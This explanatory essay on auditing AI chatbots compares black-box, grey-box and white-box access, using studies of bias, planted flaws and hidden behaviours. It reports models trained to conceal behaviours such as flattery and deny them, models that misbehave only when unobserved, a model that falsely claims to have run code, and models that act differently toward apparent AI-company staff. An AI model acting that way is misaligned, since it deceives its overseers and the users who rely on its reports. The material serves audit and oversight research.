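- **General understanding.** A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and unusual failures escape them.
- **Components.** Auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.
- **Misleading results.** A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can also train the system to pass it.
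- **Explanations.** Changing an input and watching the output often fails to identify what caused a decision. Asking the model doesn't help much, because its account of its own reasoning tends to be inaccurate.
- **Repairs.** Queries produce examples of failure, and training on those examples may leave the underlying fault in place.

Grey-box access helps most with precision. Suppose that whether Model C refers a user to a helpline depends on one word, and a new system prompt lowers that word's probability from 0.45 to 0.40. An auditor who can see the probabilities would notice the change after one query to each version. With only the text, the auditor would need about 1,530 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Real replies are harder to measure this way because many different wordings can lead to a helpline.

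With white-box access, auditors can use gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input or inside the model. This lets them search for failures directly instead of by trial and error. They can also check whether a model lacks the information it would need to fail in a particular way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. The strength of that evidence would still depend on whether the classifiers were good enough to find the information if it were there.

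Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. If they learned that everyone who wrote the training replies lived in the United States, they would know to check which helplines the model gives to users elsewhere.

| Question | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do users of Chatbot A see a source of help? | Black-box, through the website | The answer is on the screen |
| How close was the model to making a referral? | Grey-box | A reply shows only the words drawn, not their probabilities |
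| Did the model or the filter fail? | Separate access to each | The final reply combines their effects |
| Would a little retraining remove the referrals? | White-box, or a retraining service | The auditor has to change the model |
| Does the model react to a trait that the user only implies? | White-box, or very varied queries | Wording alone can't isolate the trait |
| Did the training data cause the failure? | Outside-the-box, plus retraining to confirm | Weights don't record where a behaviour came from |
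| Did staff already know about it? | Outside-the-box | Only internal records and interviews can show this |

### Cathy O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, disagreed with all five points on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

As generally understood, O'Neil's method is to obtain all the historical data she can, from companies or with regulators' help, and check how the system treated real people, rather than guess which inputs matter. This is a good way to audit a lender, which keeps a record of every applicant and decision, but the research group has no such records for Chatbot A. Getting them would require what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, so O'Neil's method needs more than queries. Old records also can't show how next month's version will behave.

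O'Neil accepts that queries can't separate components, but says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. Which part failed makes no difference to a user who needed a phone number and didn't get one. But it matters to a regulator if one company trained the model and another wrote the system prompt, because the regulator has to decide which company to hold responsible.

She calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would test for harm instead. Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations based only on outputs, so they and she disagree about whether looking inside the system gives better ones. Some people may need an explanation whatever its quality, since EU law can give someone harmed by an automated decision a right to one.

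O'Neil would leave repairs to engineers, because an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find problems, or to find only those that can be fixed. This is sensible, but someone still has to check that the repair works on messages other than the ones that failed.

These three replies hold up well for an audit of outcomes, such as how often users see a source of help, but the main dispute is about hidden faults. O'Neil says that auditors don't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. She is right if the tests cover the situations people actually meet, because an internal bias that never changes a decision harms nobody. But the mathematical bounds on black-box testing show that passing gives little evidence about conditions the tests seldom include.

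### A bias that the usual test missed

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared black-box and white-box tests on small open-weight models in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. In the black-box test of credit scoring, they changed a loan applicant's stated gender and compared the predictions. In the white-box test, they left the gender unknown and used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Pushing the activity along this direction makes the model treat the applicant as more female or more male without changing the text of the application.

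For Llama 3.1 8B, the black-box test found a gender difference of less than one percentage point in predictions of bad credit, while the white-box score was about five points. When the researchers changed the defendant's dialect in a mock criminal trial, the legal model Saul-7B showed a racial difference of under three points in convictions, while the white-box score was almost 20.

The two numbers in each pair measure different things. The black-box figure is the difference in outcomes between two sets of cases. The white-box score is the rate at which the outcome changes as the researchers push the internal signal, which doesn't happen in real defendants' cases. The score can also depend on how they calculate the direction. When they used different texts to calculate it, Saul-7B's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6, though it still pointed the same way.

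The black-box results were even less stable. When the researchers stated the defendant's race instead of implying it through dialect, Saul-7B's result went from about three points more convictions for black defendants to about 15 points fewer. They also gave the models inputs with strong indirect cues to gender, and the black-box results moved towards the white-box ones. This supports Casper and colleagues, because the usual test had missed a bias that could affect decisions. It also partly supports O'Neil, because better queries could find the bias, although looking inside the models helped show which queries to write.

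### A blinded test with planted flaws

In Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a language model had to find hidden flaws using queries alone. The researchers took records from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients and trained eight models to predict either death, or death or dependency, within six months. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model, one for each kind of flaw:

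- The model underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients.
- A known risk factor, such as age, had the opposite of its usual effect.
- The risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models (eight clean and 24 flawed) three times each. It could invent patients and receive the models' predictions for them, but it couldn't see inside the models. It was asked to look for problems of these three kinds but wasn't told that some models had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules beforehand, and a program applied them.

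GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 of them. That gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

It also reported many other problems, and the rate of false alarms depends on what counts as one. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance, and they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all, according to a classification they added after seeing the results.

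For someone deciding whether to use a model, the results on the clean models matter more. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models and averaged 17.3 problems per run, compared with 10.0 on the flawed models, so a long list was no sign of a planted flaw. The order of the list was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But on clean models, the first item passed the check in only six runs. A hospital would therefore have to check even the top item before rejecting a model.

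A short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. Its programmers knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and the program used the same measures as the check, so its success is unsurprising. Neither result shows how well an auditor would detect an unexpected kind of flaw.

The same researchers had already compared query access with full access to the weights in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026). They trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and planted a relationship in most of the networks. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 with only the network's predictions. It also found, in all three runs with the weights and all three without, a group of patients whose risk a network underestimated.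 When it had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. Only repairing a network required the weights, and GPT-6 Astra did this slightly worse than a simple script.

### Why a chatbot is harder to audit

Much of this success depends on the stroke models having so few inputs. Of their 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts. An auditor can test a patient with none of these features, then each feature alone, then each pair, using 1 + 21 + 210 = 232 invented patients. By contrast, a ten-word message drawn from a 5,000-word vocabulary has about 10³⁷ possible versions. Most are nonsense, but no auditor could list all the sensible ones.

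The stroke models also return exactly the same number each time for the same input, so a single query can reveal a small change in risk. A chatbot's reply varies by chance, someone has to score it, and it may depend on what the user said 20 messages earlier. Liu and Yang suggest that their audits may have been easier because clinical models are simple.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test for chatbots. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

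It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best black-box tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools were less useful overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models trained more strongly against confessing.

In one set of runs, the model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs through conversation, in eight with a tool that displayed features of the model's internal activity, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

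Weights may still be useful for auditing chatbots. The investigator sometimes followed false leads from noisy tools, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same information. The best black-box tools also relied on control over the format of the conversation, which the group wouldn't have through Chatbot A's website.

Finetuning may reveal behaviours that prompts don't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency would need less training to show it openly.

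They first tested five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its system prompt implied that nobody was checking. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models, but limited retraining succeeded. They then tried a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Retraining with only 5% of the trainable weights free to change brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full retraining produced. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search hadn't found in this model, stayed at zero.

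The group could use this method if it suspected that Model C discourages people from seeking help in some situation but didn't know which. It would still have to name the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so it's too early to say how much it would add.

### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

The group can inspect and retrain Model C but not Chatbot A. Results from Kane and colleagues are a good reason not to treat findings about C as evidence about A. Gemma 3 27B produces what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation, whereas Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. Gemma also differed from the other two under limited retraining, although the paper gives different figures for how much of the model had to change (15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another). An auditor could have examined OLMo and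 all its training data without learning that Gemma had this problem. If open models of similar size differ this much, findings about one of them can't establish how a closed model behaves.

An open model is more useful for testing a method, as with the copy of Model C retrained to stop making referrals after the tenth message. But the group should plant such faults in several ways. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The group doesn't know which kind Chatbot A resembles more, so a success on one altered copy could make the audit look far more sensitive than it is.

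An open model can also suggest a cause to test for in a commercial chatbot. Suppose the group finds that an internal signal for explicit talk of suicide drives Model C's referrals, so that indirect messages often get none. It could then write 50 pairs of messages, one explicit and one indirect, and send them to Chatbot A, though it would still be learning about A only from A's replies. If A gave referrals for 49 of the explicit messages but only 35 of the indirect ones, it would have the same weakness, but perhaps for another reason, such as a keyword filter. If it gave as many referrals for the indirect messages, the group would have no evidence that A shares the weakness.

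The same applies to searches for failures. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models. Researchers learned that these attacks worked on the closed models only by testing them there.

When a closed service runs the same weights as an open model, auditors can learn about the model by inspecting those weights, but not about the service's system prompt or filters.

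### Access without handing over the weights

Companies fear that auditors could leak their models, but auditors can learn a lot without receiving a copy. A company could return the probabilities of chosen words and offer limited retraining through its API. Kane and colleagues suggest such retraining as a way to use their method on closed models.

Casper and colleagues describe a fuller arrangement called de facto white-box access. The auditor writes a program that examines or changes the model, and the company runs it on its own servers and returns the results. The auditor might first develop the program on a mock version of the model. The company still has to check the results before returning them, because some internal measurements could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, the non-profit OpenMined has tried a secure system of this general kind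 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Auditors can also work at the company. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

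On-site access is mainly useful for questions about the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and with model alignment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents during development. Apollo hopes to do such work itself, but its argument is sound for those incidents. The argument matters less for the group's question, because distressed users use only the released product. An on-site auditor could still find out how often the helpline banner appears in real conversations, which the group can only estimate.

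Documents alone may not be enough for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and mainly needs access to people. Krywko also reports a finding by the research lab Transluce that models tend to answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor using an employee's account should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

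### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level adds to the access of the one below it:

| Level | Access | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months of API access to several versions, with word probabilities, switches for safety filters and some internal information | Intentional concealment, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
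| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with staff interviews, safety documents, and samples of logs and training data | Problems outside the samples, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of white-box access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

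The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon.

The research group's audit doesn't reach even the first level. Brundage and colleagues call the API access at that level black-box, but Casper and colleagues would classify it as grey-box because it includes word probabilities. The filter switches would be particularly useful because the group could send Chatbot A the same messages with the filter on and off and measure how many referrals depend on the filter.

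The levels measure confidence in claims about a company's safety and security, so a higher level doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of what users see. Brundage and colleagues warn about "configuration drift", in which an audit is accurate for one set-up but the company's product uses another. For example, a reviewer with full access to a model's weights could spend weeks testing it with a system prompt that the company has since replaced. At the second level, auditors are supposed to check that they are testing the models and systems the company has released. As a further check, they could send some of their test messages through an ordinary account on the website.
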